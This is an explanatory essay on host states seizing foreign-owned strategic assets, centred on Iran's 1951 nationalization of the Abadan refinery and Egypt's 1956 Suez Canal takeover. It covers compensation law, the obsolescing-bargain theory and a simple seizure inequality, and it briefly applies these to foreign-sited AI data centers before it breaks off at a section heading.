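# Host-State Seizure of Foreign-Owned Strategic Assets: Abadan, Suez and the Risk to AI Data Centers Abroad

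## Expropriation, and what happened at Abadan and Suez

Expropriation is a state's taking of private property, with or without payment. When a foreign company owns the property, two governments have an interest in it: the host state, where the asset is, and the home state, where the owner is based. Nationalization is expropriation that puts a company or a whole industry under state ownership. Lawyers often use the two words interchangeably, according to *Expropriation* (2012), a guide from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. Two of the best-known cases are Iran's takeover of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC), now BP, in 1951 and Egypt's takeover of the Suez Canal Company in 1956. Iran then found almost no buyers for its oil and eventually handed control of the industry back to foreign companies, including AIOC. Egypt kept the canal running and still owns it.

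The seizures at Abadan and Suez were direct expropriations, in which a law or decree transfers the title or officials occupy the site. A state can get much the same result through creeping expropriation, which uses taxes, rules or forced terms to strip an owner of control or profit while leaving the legal title in place. It happens in stages, and no single stage has to amount to a taking. This makes it hard to prove, because every state taxes and regulates. A government that regulates in good faith for a public purpose, and treats foreigners and its own citizens alike, normally owes nothing even to a company that loses heavily. A host state carrying out a creeping expropriation will therefore usually deny that it is taking anything, as UNCTAD points out, and will offer no payment. The owner then has to persuade a tribunal that the measures together amount to expropriation.

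AIOC and the Suez Canal Company both operated under concessions, contracts by which a state lets a company run a resource or facility for a fixed term in return for payments. In 1901 Iran granted its first oil concession to the investor William Knox D'Arcy, giving him the exclusive right to extract, refine and transport oil for 60 years in all but five northern provinces. In exchange, the companies he set up owed the government 16% of their annual profits, and all their property was to pass to Iran when the term ended. *Some Documents on the Nationalization of the Oil Industry in Iran*, a pamphlet in which the Iranian Embassy presented Iran's side of the dispute to Americans, gives these terms. A new agreement in 1933 moved the end date from 1961 to 31 December 1993. Herbert Morrison, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in May 1951 that the company's assets in Iran would still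 go to the Iranian government without payment on that date (Hansard, 1951).

A host state that has granted a concession is already due to receive the asset when the concession ends, and a seizure brings that date forward. Iran took its asset 42 years early, and Egypt, whose agreement with the canal company ran to 1968, took the canal 12 years early. Such a seizure also breaks a contract. Iran's 1933 agreement barred the government from annulling the concession or changing its terms by any later law, and it sent disputes to arbitration. Britain relied on both clauses before the International Court of Justice in the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case (United Kingdom v. Iran)* (1951).

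The meaning of "strategic" is less settled, and no treaty defines it. An asset is usually called strategic if its loss would hurt a state as well as the shareholders, because the state depends on it for fuel, transport, defense or something else it cannot quickly get elsewhere. Price is a poor guide, since a hotel chain may be worth more than a pipeline but is easier to do without. Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951), written as the crisis at AIOC's refinery at Abadan was building, applied roughly this test. It reported that other Middle Eastern fields could pump more crude oil to make up for Iran's, but that nobody could replace the refinery's capacity for a long time.

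### What a host state owes

Hardly anyone disputes that a state may expropriate. International law requires that the taking serve a public purpose, not discriminate, follow due process and come with compensation. Most of the disagreement has been about compensation.

The position of the investors' governments goes back to a note that Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, sent to Mexico's ambassador on 21 July 1938. Mexico had been breaking up American-owned farms for its land reform since 1915. The owners of those taken since 1927 valued them at $10,132,388 and had received nothing. In the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)* (1938), Hull accepted Mexico's right to take land for public purposes but insisted on "adequate, effective and prompt compensation". Lawyers now call this the Hull formula and usually put "prompt" first.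 Adequate has come to mean full market value, effective means money the owner can take out of the country and spend, and prompt means without long delay. Hull also used "expropriation" more narrowly than most writers do today. He considered a taking without payment to be confiscation, even if the government promised to pay one day. Mexico had also seized American oil properties in March 1938. In the US State Department's 1940 note to the same ambassador, Hull applied the rule to them and wrote that the taking was not legal without such payment.

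Mexico's foreign minister, Eduardo Hay, rejected the premise. He argued that a foreigner who comes to a country for gain accepts its risks along with its advantages, and cannot claim a safer position than the country's own citizens have. Time's *Mexico Apparent Failure* reported the core of his reply, that no principle of international law required immediate payment, "nor even deferred compensation", for expropriations of a general and impersonal kind. He had a point, since a poor government that had to pay the full market price in cash before it could redistribute land would in practice never redistribute any. Hull answered that a government free to pay when it found it convenient could take far more than it was ever able or willing to pay for. Both objections were sound, which may be why the argument lasted so long.

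After the war, countries that shared Mexico's position had a majority in the UN General Assembly. The United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, a history of the text, records that the Assembly adopted resolution 1803 on 14 December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The resolution affirmed that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth, a claim that its supporters derived from the right to self-determination. The wording on payment was a compromise. Under paragraph 4 of the UN General Assembly's *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources* (1962), an owner is due "appropriate compensation", in accordance with both the host state's own rules and international law. The paragraph includes neither Hull's three adjectives nor Hay's claim that nothing need be due. The owner must go through the host state's courts first, and arbitration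 follows only if the parties agree to it. Paragraph 8 helps the investor by obliging states to honor investment agreements "freely entered into". The word "freely" left room for dispute, and Iran, for example, had been saying for years that Britain forced the 1933 agreement on it.

*"Indirect Expropriation" and the "Right to Regulate" in International Investment Law* (Yannaca-Small, 2004) describes how the General Assembly adopted a charter in 1974 that left disputes over payment to the host state's own law and courts, and how investment treaties later brought the Hull formula back into general use. The seizures at Abadan and Suez came between Hull's note and resolution 1803, when the two camps had not yet agreed even on wording.

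### Abadan, 1951 to 1954

AIOC was formally a private company, but the British government had held a majority of its voting stock since 1914. According to a Treasury minister in Hansard (1952), the government owned £11,250,000 of the £20,137,500 of ordinary stock, or about 56%, and had the right to appoint two of the twelve directors. It did not run AIOC from day to day, but Iranians could reasonably see the company as an arm of the British state.

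Its refinery on Abadan, an island at the head of the Persian Gulf, opened in 1912 with a capacity of 120,000 tons a year and grew into the largest in the world, according to the Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* (the firm used that name until 1935). By 1951 it could process 500,000 barrels a day. AIOC met a quarter of Britain's oil needs, including the Royal Navy's fuel, and Britain could pay for that oil in pounds when it was short of dollars. AIOC also paid £118 million in British taxes from 1933 through 1948, more than its net profits of £115 million, according to Painter and Brew's *The Oil Issue in Iran*. The Foreign Office historian Rohan Butler called the refinery "the greatest single British investment overseas" in *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, written for a secret inquiry into how Britain had lost it. The Foreign Office received his report in 1962, but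 the government didn't publish it until sixty years later, according to *What the Butler saw* (2022).

The lower house of Iran's parliament, the Majlis, approved the principle of nationalizing the oil industry on 15 March 1951, and the Senate followed on 20 March. The campaign grew out of anger at the terms of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (AIOC) and at British interference in Iranian politics. A second law, which received the shah's assent on 1 May, set out how to carry out the nationalization. According to the translation read to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1951), the government was "bound to dispossess at once the former Anglo-Iranian Oil Company". It could set aside up to 25% of current oil revenue, after costs, against the company's claims. Existing customers could go on buying their usual quantities at world prices, and the law's drafters evidently expected them to do so. A new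 state company, the National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC), was to replace AIOC, and Mohammad Mosaddeq, who had led the campaign, became prime minister.

AIOC asked for arbitration on 8 May 1951. Iran's finance minister replied on 20 May that nationalization was not a matter for arbitration and that no international authority was competent to look into it. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice six days later. On 22 July 1952 the judges ruled, by nine votes to five, that they had no jurisdiction (US State Department, *Editorial Note*). They held that the concession was a contract between a government and a company, not a treaty between two states. The court never decided whether Iran had been entitled to nationalize the company.

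Talks failed over the summer of 1951, the refinery shut down, and on 3 October the cruiser HMS Mauritius took the last 280 or so British staff from Abadan to Basra in Iraq. Beck (2006), in *The Lessons of Abadan and Suez for British Foreign Policymakers*, quotes The Times's description of the episode as "a humiliating defeat". Iran held the wells and the largest refinery in the world but could sell almost none of their oil. Britain and Iran broke off diplomatic relations in October 1952. In August 1953 a coup organized by the American and British intelligence services removed Mosaddeq.

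A settlement followed in August 1954. Iran's oil remained formally nationalized, but a consortium of foreign companies, five of the original members American, took effective control of the industry. AIOC, which renamed itself British Petroleum that year, lost its monopoly but received the largest single share of the consortium, 40%. That November, the chancellor of the exchequer valued the government's holding in the company at about £201 million at current share prices (Hansard, 1954).

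### Suez, 1956 to 1958

The Suez Canal Company was an Egyptian company with its head office in Paris. It operated the canal under a 99-year concession that ran from the canal's opening in 1869. The British government owned about 44% of the shares, which Benjamin Disraeli's government had bought from Egypt's indebted ruler in 1875 for £4 million. French private investors held most of the rest, and Egypt had no significant stake left.

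Free passage through the canal mattered more to Britain than the dividends, welcome as they were. *What's the Context?* (2016), by the British government's historians, explains that Britain's oil supplies and its trade routes to Asia and the southern hemisphere depended on that passage. The prime minister, Anthony Eden, complained that "the Egyptian has his thumb on our windpipe". Keeping the canal open did not strictly require British shareholders, only an operator competent and willing to let ships through. British ministers doubted that Egypt could be that operator. The Americans, who did not rely on the canal for their own oil, were readier to believe it could.

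President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced the nationalization of the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956, days after the United States and Britain had withdrawn their offers to help pay for a dam at Aswan. Britain and France pressed for international control of the canal through August and early September. Most of the company's foreign pilots, who guided ships through the canal, stayed at their posts until mid-September, when they walked out together. The Egyptian canal authority kept traffic moving with its remaining pilots and new recruits.

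Diplomacy continued into October while Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt. According to Origins' *The Suez Crisis (1956)*, Israel invaded the Sinai on 29 October, British and French paratroopers landed along the canal on 5 November, and American political and financial pressure helped force a ceasefire, which took effect on 7 November. British and French troops left in December, Eden resigned in January 1957, and the Israelis left the Sinai in March.

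When the attack began, Egypt sank ships across the canal, closing the waterway that Britain had meant to secure. A United Nations salvage fleet cleared the wrecks, and the canal reopened to full traffic in April 1957 under Egyptian management. In July 1958 Egypt and the old company's representatives signed a final settlement, under which Egypt paid compensation and kept the canal.

### AI data centers

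An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips, with the power supply, cooling and networks that keep them working. It produces compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Its machines may also hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and can be copied as a file. Governments have begun to treat these centers much as earlier governments treated refineries and canals. Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since 2022. Their reasons are partly economic and partly military. Businesses and armed forces increasingly rely on AI, very few companies make the chips, and a large site with enough electricity takes a long time to build. Many AI data centers are outside their owner's home country. If a host state seized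 one, it would hold the buildings and the chips, as Iran held the wells and the refinery in 1952, but it would not necessarily benefit from them.

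## Why and when a host state seizes a foreign asset

A foreign investor usually gets its best terms before it has spent any money. In 1900 Iran was bankrupt, the shah urgently needed cash, and prospectors had been looking for oil there since 1878 with little success. Officials had good reason to expect D'Arcy's oil concession to lapse as others had, according to Navabi's doctoral thesis, *Iranian politics and the origins of the Anglo-Iranian oil dispute of 1950-1951* (1998). Promising him sixty years therefore seemed to be giving up little, and D'Arcy did nearly go bankrupt before the venture made money. By the 1930s the oil was flowing, and educated Iranians were asking whether the concession was legal.

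Raymond Vernon, an American economist, named this pattern the obsolescing bargain in 1971. At first the host state lacks the capital or technical knowledge to develop a resource, and the investor can take its money to another country, so the host offers low taxes and a long contract. Once the investor has built a refinery, it can't move it, so its threat to leave loses most of its force. The risk that justified the generous terms has also passed, and local staff are learning the work. The host then asks for more. The owner can't recover the construction money whether it stays or leaves, so it will give in as long as staying earns more than leaving.

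Rich countries do this too. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) gives the example of Britain, which raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982. Seizure is the most extreme step in the process, and a host state can stop well short of it.

Vernon's idea fits mines and oil fields best, and some scholars doubt that it holds for factories. In the Mexican car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, so the manufacturers' bargaining position may have improved with time. Owners can also slow their loss of bargaining power by investing in stages. Executives in the chemical and petrochemical industries departed from the best engineering plan so that they would have something new to offer whenever a host pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project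 in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages.

### The choice as an inequality

The obsolescing bargain explains why a host's position improves, but not when the host will go as far as seizure. For that a simple comparison helps. A host state that cares only about money should seize an asset if

s × R − P > T

Here R is the asset's yearly net income, s is the share of that income the host can keep earning without the owner, P is the yearly cost of any penalties, and T is the tax or royalty the host already receives.

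Suppose R is 100, T is 30 and P is 20. If the host can run the asset nearly as well as the owner did, with s at 0.9, seizure brings in 90 − 20 = 70 a year, which is 40 more than the owner's payment. If the host can barely run the asset or sell its output, with s at 0.1, seizure brings in 10 − 20 = −10 a year, which is 40 less than the payment. The host breaks even when s is 0.5. Raising the payment from 30 to 50 moves the break-even point to 0.7, and so does a home state adding 20 to the penalties. The host has to guess s and P because it learns their values only after it seizes the asset.

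Discounting means counting a sum due later as worth less than the same sum today. It can change the host's decision when the gains and losses come at different times, but not when every figure stays the same from year to year, because then it shrinks both sides of the inequality equally. Suppose the host can run a seized plant well for three years, at s = 0.9, before the machinery wears out and s drops to 0.1 for good. Compared with the old contract, the host is 40 a year better off for three years and 40 a year worse off ever after. At a discount rate of 10% a year, counting the first year in full, the gains are worth 109 today and the losses 331, so the seizure is a mistake. At 30% the gains are worth 94 and the losses 79, so the seizure leaves the host better off, as it does at any rate above about 26%.

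Few treasuries would use a rate like that, but a leader who expects to leave office in a few years may think that way. If buyers instead stay away for the first three years and then come back, seizure pays only for a patient host.

P is the hardest term to estimate. It includes lost sales of other goods, lost aid and any compensation the host ends up paying, spread over the years. It also includes the foreign investment lost afterwards. A Bank of Canada paper, *Expropriation Risk and FDI in Developing Countries* (2017), found that a one-standard-deviation fall in expropriation risk was associated with 72% more foreign direct investment. This is a correlation, and safe countries tend to attract investors for other reasons too. Lost investment adds little to P for a country that investors already avoid.

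### Know-how and future investment as protection

An owner can keep s low by design. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz pointed out in 1984 that a company can put different parts of an operation in different countries, or choose a technology that is difficult to run without outside help. *Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp 2012) develops this idea into a fuller model. In it, the firm's technological edge over the government takes the place of legal property rights, because a government that would run the plant badly has little reason to take it. The edge is larger in some industries than in others, so the model also predicts that governments will first seize the industries that are easiest to run.

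A host that could run the asset well on its own might still not seize it if it wanted the owner to keep investing. But the owner has to invest first. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts, 2015) models this as a game in which a firm decides whether to invest and the government then decides whether to expropriate. If the game ends there and nothing else restrains the government, it will expropriate, and a firm that expects this will not invest.

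Thomas and Worrall let the two sides meet again every year without a fixed end. No court can enforce their contract. Each year the company invests, and the host either accepts its agreed payment or takes the whole of that year's output. If it takes the output, the company never invests there again. The host therefore keeps its word as long as

this year's payment + the discounted value of all later payments ≥ this year's output

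If output is 100 and the host receives a payment of 30 every year, it will wait as long as it values next year's dollar at 70 cents or more. If it values that dollar at only 65 cents, all the payments together are worth about 86 to it, so it will take the 100.

The company could respond to the risk of seizure by investing less, which leaves less to take. Thomas and Worrall show that it can do better by delaying its payments to the host. A host that is owed a lot in the near future has more to lose by seizing, so the company can safely invest more as the payments come closer. Investment starts too low and rises over time, in some cases to the level that would be efficient if contracts were enforceable, while the company's expected future returns fall.

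Thomas and Worrall (1994) present the published version of their model as an extension of the obsolescing bargain. The model also makes the bargain look less like a betrayal, because both sides expected the host's share to grow, and its growth keeps the host from seizing the asset. In Vernon's account, the host demands a bigger share because the owner can't withdraw its investment.

The oil industry seems to behave roughly this way. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) examined all the major oil companies' assets that began production between 1974 and 1999, and found that investment, production and tax payments came later where property rights were weak. However, companies might have delayed simply because they were nervous.

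The model's weak point is probably the threat never to return, because a company may find it hard to stay away once a new government offers good terms. AIOC, for example, went back to Iran in 1954.

### How often states seize, and when

Stephen Kobrin, an American management scholar, made the first large count of seizures. He found that foreign owners had to give up ownership of at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. His count includes formal expropriation, forced sales, contract changes that transferred ownership, and seizures outside the law. The firms' book value (what their assets had cost, less depreciation) was 4.4% of that of all foreign-owned business in those countries at the end of 1976, so most foreign capital there stayed in its owners' hands. Thomas and Worrall quote Kobrin's estimate alongside another, that host states took nearly 20% of all foreign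 assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, mostly in Cuba.

Counting seizures by firm can mislead, because Sri Lanka's takeover of 233 tea estates would count 233 times as much as Chile's takeover of the giant copper company Anaconda. Kobrin therefore also counted "acts", each covering any number of firms in a single industry, country and year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, used this measure and reports 598 acts in 79 developing countries from 1960 to 1985. Acts became more common from the mid-1960s, were most frequent in the 1970s and dropped sharply after 1980.

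Kobrin had four explanations for the drop. By 1976 host states had nationalized almost all of their oil and mining, so there was little left to take. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Governments had become good enough at taxing and regulating foreign companies that they no longer needed to own them. And after the oil shocks they needed foreign capital badly. Better taxation and regulation raise T, which makes seizure less attractive even to a host that could run the asset. A greater need for foreign capital raises P.

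Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992 and agreed that the decline was continuing. Minor thought expropriation was unlikely to return soon, partly because governments selling off their state companies would not be eager to acquire new ones. Kennedy was less sure and warned that debt and a shortage of capital could provoke another round. Seizures did increase from the mid-1990s but stayed below the level of the 1970s. Mining and petroleum firms remained the most exposed.

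The later wave reached the oil industry when prices were high. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when the oil price was high and when political institutions were weak. An earlier version, which they summarized for the website VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations up to 2002. It measured the oil price against its long-term trend, and institutions by the limits on the executive's power and the level of democracy. The results held with country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself at other times. So they can't be explained by lasting differences between countries, such as whether a country was once a colony.

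The effect of oil prices on seizures is harder to establish than the effect of institutions, because the world price is much the same for every country in a given year. Most of the nationalizations came in the 1970s, when oil was expensive but newly independent states were also asserting themselves and copying one another. Seizures nearly disappeared when the price fell and came back when it rose, which supports the finding. In June 2007, during a record price spike, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon projects worth billions of dollars in Venezuela.

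A high oil price can lead a host to seize an asset even though a tax that rose with the price would give it the windfall and leave the more efficient operator in charge. Guriev and colleagues explain that the host is both a party to the contract and the only authority that could enforce it, so it may break a promise to keep to such a tax when the immediate gain from seizure outweighs its interest in keeping that promise.

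Under the inequality, a price rise can also give the host a reason to seize. Suppose s is 0.45, the tax is 30% of income, and the penalties are 20. When R is 100, seizure yields 45 − 20 = 25, which is less than the tax of 30. If the price rises and R doubles to 200, seizure yields 90 − 20 = 70, which is more than the tax of 60. The host now gains by seizing because the penalties stayed the same while the income and the tax doubled.

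### Leaders and their motives

Kennedy's figures suggest that politics matters at least as much as financial calculation. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in those 79 countries, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts. Kennedy selected these 28 because they had seized foreign firms in every major sector of the economy, then used case studies to look for what they had in common. Nineteen had come to power through a coup, a revolution or a violent struggle for independence. Seven had won elections or led a popular anti-colonial movement. The other two, in Morocco and in Trinidad and Tobago, were under pressure from radicals and hoped that expropriation would make them more popular.

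Most of the leaders on Kennedy's list, which includes Nasser, were committed nationalists who had the army's support and few checks on their power. They governed countries that depended heavily on foreigners, usually because of colonial rule. Leaders who had taken power by force also tended to think that contracts signed by a discredited predecessor did not bind them.

Kennedy compares Salvador Allende in Chile, João Goulart in Brazil, Juan Perón in Argentina and Víctor Paz in Bolivia. All four were elected leaders who favored state ownership, and the army at first deferred to each of them. Only Allende seized foreign firms across the whole economy. Foreign companies still dominated copper, Chile's most important industry, while in the other three countries earlier governments had already nationalized such industries or foreigners had never controlled them. Because Kennedy mostly compared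 governments that seized a lot with governments that seized less, the study explains the scale of seizures better than it explains why a government makes its first.

The inequality can take in such motives with one more term, V, for what a seizure is worth to the leader politically:

s × R − P + V > T

In the example with s at 0.1, V would have to exceed 40 a year. The leader gets V but the whole country bears P, so a seizure can benefit a government and harm the people it governs. Nobody can observe V directly, so an analyst who sets it high enough can explain any seizure after the fact.

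### Iran: a better offer, too late

AIOC paid Iran £69.4 million from 1933 through 1948, according to Painter and Brew. If the company's net profits were calculated after that payment and its British taxes, the three sums total about £303 million, of which Iran received 23%. This share is only a rough guide to T because AIOC also earned money outside Iran. But Iranians could see that the British treasury was making more from the company than their own government was.

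In 1949 Iran's finance minister, Abbasqoli Golsha'ian, asked for an equal split of the profits, like the one Venezuela had agreed with its oil companies the year before. AIOC refused. Unlike British companies, American companies could subtract taxes paid to foreign governments from what they owed at home, so an equal split would have cost AIOC more than it cost its American rivals. The company instead offered to raise its royalty from 4 to 6 shillings a ton and make some other payments, which would have lifted Iran's total for 1948 and 1949 from £22.7 million to £41.6 million. The shah made Golsha'ian accept the deal, known as the Supplemental Agreement, but the Majlis never ratified it.

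Then the company had the best year in its history. In 1950 sales rose by about 26% and prices by about 20%, and trading profit went from £38.7 million to £81.3 million. *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran* (Norouzi, 2025) reprints the chairman Sir William Fraser's statement to stockholders, which gives these figures. A royalty fixed by the ton rises with sales but not with prices, so R was growing faster than T. At the end of December 1950, the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), which produced Saudi Arabia's oil, agreed to share its profits equally with the Saudi government.

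AIOC now told Iran's prime minister, General Ali Razmara, that it was willing to consider a similar agreement. It also arranged to advance £5 million at once and £2 million a month for the rest of 1951. Fraser complained that Razmara kept the offer and the advances secret, and that the Iranian public did not hear of them until some time after 19 February, when Mosaddeq formally proposed nationalization to the parliament's oil committee. Fraser was defending his record to shareholders, and he left out how long the company had resisted an equal split. But if he was right about the secrecy, the deputies who turned to nationalization that winter were comparing it with the old terms.

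A public offer might not have changed the outcome. With an equal split, the host state in the worked example gains from seizure only if s exceeds 0.7. Iran's leaders may well have believed that it would, since the nationalization law was based on the assumption that existing customers would keep buying. In June 1951 AIOC offered £10 million immediately and £3 million a month from July until the two sides reached an agreement. The Iranian delegates rejected the offer within half an hour, by Fraser's account.

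The demand for nationalization was about more than money. Navabi traces it back to at least 1944, before the arguments over the Supplemental Agreement or the Aramco deal. By 1951 the movement's supporters ranged from the clergy to the banned communist party, groups that disagreed about most things but wanted foreign influence gone. AIOC had strengthened their case by bribing deputies and newspaper editors. In 1950, 80% of its unskilled workers still had no company housing. Abdelrehim, Maltby and Toms describe in *Oil Nationalization and Managerial Response* how Iran justified the seizure by accusing AIOC of discriminating against Iranian employees as well as dividing the profits unfairly. Paying Iran a few million pounds more would have addressed only the complaint about profits.

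Kobrin found that in the oil industry one country's seizure encouraged the next, but Iran's had the opposite effect. Navabi writes that no other oil-producing country considered nationalization for many years afterwards. Their governments had seen in Iran how low s could fall and how high P could go.

### Egypt: a seizure planned before Aswan

Egypt was getting far less from its asset than Iran was. In the speech announcing the seizure, Nasser put the canal company's 1955 income at 35 million pounds and Egypt's share at 1 million. The 35 million was revenue, but even if costs took half of it, R would be about 17 million and T only 1 million. Egypt could then have lost three-quarters of the canal's profits and still gained from the seizure, as long as penalties stayed below about 3 million pounds a year.

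Egypt had a reason to wait for the canal concession to expire, since a seizure gained it only 12 extra years of income, compared with 42 for Iran. Discounting narrows that difference, because at 10% a year, 12 years of a steady gain are worth about 7.5 times the yearly amount and 42 years about 10.8 times. Waiting also meant trusting Britain and France to hand over the canal on time.

According to *What's the Context?*, election-year politics played a part in the American withdrawal of aid for the Aswan Dam. American officials were also annoyed that Egypt had bought arms from Czechoslovakia and recognized Communist China. Nasser presented the nationalization as a direct reply to the withdrawal, which left Egypt needing another source of money. It also meant that the United States and Britain could no longer threaten to withdraw that aid. Sri Lanka reacted similarly in 1963, when it lost its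 American aid for seizing some oil companies' property and went on to nationalize nearly all the rest.

But Egypt had been making demands meant to weaken the company's position since 1954, and *What's the Context?* concludes that the seizure had clearly been in preparation for some time, so Nasser was not only reacting. He also had reasons unrelated to the dam. He wanted the revenue and a chance to show that Egypt could defy the West, and a success would strengthen him against opponents at home, above all the Muslim Brotherhood.

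Egypt could have prepared to run the canal without having decided to seize it. A government that expected to receive the canal in 1968 would have needed trained staff and a plan anyway, and it might have pressed the company for better terms in the meantime. Most likely, Nasser already wanted the canal and had the means ready, and the withdrawal of the Aswan loan determined when he acted. With the loan in place, he might have waited, perhaps even until 1968.

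Nasser had also considered the penalties. Britain already had more military commitments in the region than it could easily meet, and he judged that the United States was unlikely to support an attack. He expected the United Nations to accept his assurance that the canal would stay open to shipping. He was right about the Americans, but Britain and France attacked anyway. He could keep his assurance only if Egyptian technicians, many of them trained by the Soviet Union, could keep the ships moving.

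## Running a seized plant without its foreign staff

In September 1956, Egypt had to replace about a hundred ship's pilots. In 1951, Iran had to replace more than 4,000 foreigners, from workshop foremen to the general manager. Both countries did the work better than the old owners had expected. The canal carried as many ships as before, but the Abadan refinery ran at about a twentieth of its capacity. The amount a host state can earn from a seized asset (s in the inequality) depends partly on whether its people can run it and partly on whether anyone will pay for what it produces. The two are easy to confuse because a lack of skilled staff and a lack of buyers can each leave a refinery idle.

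### Who did what at Abadan

A refinery separates crude oil into products by heating it and feeding it into a tall column, where lighter parts such as gasoline rise as vapor and heavier parts such as fuel oil collect lower down. Abadan also had a catalytic cracking plant, which breaks heavy oil into more gasoline. American engineers had set up the cracking plant for the British, and Time mentioned how intricate it was in June 1951, when it doubted that Iranians could run the refinery well. The refinery ran day and night and relied on pipelines from inland oil fields, power stations, water pumps, workshops, storage tanks and jetties. If no tankers come for the products, the tanks fill up and the operators have to shut the units down.

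Few of the people doing this work were foreign. Jefroudi (2017), in *If I deserve it, it should be paid to me*, a doctoral thesis on Iran's oil workers, puts AIOC's workforce in Iran at about 56,000 at the start of 1949, not counting about 15,000 who worked for contractors. The company employed 3,095 foreigners on salaries and 1,163 on wages, together less than 8% of the total. At Abadan, all the unskilled workers and all but nine of the 9,500 skilled workers were Iranian. Iranians also made up nine-tenths of the artisans, a class that included foremen.

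The foreigners were concentrated at the top. AIOC sorted the salaried staff whom it could promote into five grades, from C up to G, the grade of the administrators. In 1952 NIOC published the numbers for Abadan, which Jefroudi reproduces:

| Grade | Iranians | Foreigners | Iranian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G (highest) | 18 | 192 | 9% |
| F | 56 | 204 | 22% |
| E | 48 | 360 | 12% |
| D | 136 | 465 | 23% |
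| C (lowest) | 393 | 687 | 36% |
| All grades | 651 | 1,908 | 25% |

NIOC collected these figures to show that the company had discriminated against Iranians, but Time had reported much the same a year earlier. According to Time, no more than 30 of the company's 300 most senior officials were Iranian, and most of those were administrators rather than engineers. By NIOC's count, only 20 Iranians in the oil fields held what it considered responsible jobs.

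AIOC had promised in 1933 to reduce its foreign staff progressively, but the two sides never agreed on what that meant. Mosaddeq took it to mean fewer foreigners. He told the Majlis in December 1950 that the company had about 2,000 in 1933 and 4,200 by 1947, when it should have had 500. The promise could also be read as requiring a rising percentage of Iranians, which a growing company could achieve while hiring more foreigners every year. AIOC lengthened its apprenticeships from three years to five, opened a technical institute in 1939, and employed a larger share of local people than the American companies in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia did. As a result, many Iranians could operate the plant, but very few had ever been in charge of it. Whether or not AIOC intended this, it gave the company some of the protection that Eaton and Gersovitz described, since a government would hesitate to take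 a refinery that it had no managers for.

### How the British left

Neither the British nor the Iranians could run the refinery without the other. It had already stopped once while the British were still there. In mid-April 1951, strikers picketed it until it shut down, and nearly 20,000 people marched through Abadan demanding nationalization, according to a news report from the time reprinted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2026).

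Iranian officials raised their flag over AIOC's main building in June and took over the general manager's office on the 28th, after he had resigned. Tankers stopped calling at the end of June, according to the AIOC chairman's statement to stockholders, which Norouzi reprints. Most of the British staff were still in Iran then, although Jefroudi describes them as leaving before the tankers stopped. The refinery had nowhere to put its products and shut down over the summer.

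The British staff refused NIOC's job offers, and most left in August. The last British, Indian and Pakistani technicians left the oil fields on 26 August, and nobody from the Iranian oil board was there to take over, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Withdrawal of Britons* (Press, 1951). About 360 of the roughly 3,500 Britons who had worked at Abadan stayed as a skeleton staff.

On 12 September Mosaddeq told the American envoy Averell Harriman that the remaining British staff had 15 days to sign on with NIOC or leave, but Harriman refused to pass the message on. *Text of Premier Mossadegh's Order (Sept. 1951)* (Norouzi, 2026) records that on 27 September each man received a notice by hand telling him to turn over his duties to an Iranian and leave the country by 4 October. Mosaddeq's covering order asked Iranian staff to treat the British so well that they would leave with "the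 best feelings towards Iran". Estimates of how many British staff remained range from 317 to 350. Most sailed on 3 October, and the refinery's director flew out the next day. By then the gas flares that had burned above Abadan for years were out, Time reported in *Iran Darkness in Abadan*.

Iran looked for replacements in Europe. Manucher Farmanfarmaian, who had run the oil department of Iran's finance ministry, recalled in his memoirs that the governments of West Germany, Sweden, Austria and Switzerland came under pressure not to let technicians hired by NIOC leave for Iran. Whatever those governments did, hardly anyone came. NIOC's staff list for 1953 includes no foreigners, although one Indian and eleven Pakistani skilled workers had stayed on.

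### What the Iranians kept running

British officials thought NIOC incapable of running the industry, according to Biglari and Abdul Razak (2023) in *Resource Imperialism and Resistance*. In February 1954, eight foreign oil companies, including AIOC, were preparing to form the consortium that would take over Iran's oil, and they sent a team of experts to tour the fields for six days. The team inspected the wells, pipelines, power stations, workshops, telephones and ice-making plant, and found everything except the transport in unexpectedly good condition. The main shortages were of supervisors and spare parts. The companies had nothing to gain by flattering NIOC just before bargaining with the Iranian government over who should manage the industry, so their report deserves some weight.

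A Foreign Office working group reached a similar view that month. It noted that everything still ran on the company's model and that Iranians had been promoted to the empty posts, and some had also moved into the empty houses.

Jefroudi notes that the harshest accounts came from Iranians who held positions in NIOC. They complained that the company stores had run short of important goods and that managers were neglecting the buses and clinics. The visitors mostly looked at machinery, so their accounts and the Iranians' may both be accurate.

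NIOC kept nearly everyone on. It had 55,512 employees in 1953, slightly fewer than AIOC had in 1949, and it paid them in full throughout, although many had little to do. It sent some to mend the roads in Abadan. The contract workers lost their jobs, as did many of the 10,000 or so cooks, gardeners and servants from British households. NIOC therefore paid nearly the whole wage bill of the world's largest refinery while producing only enough to supply Iran.

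### Lack of skill or lack of buyers?

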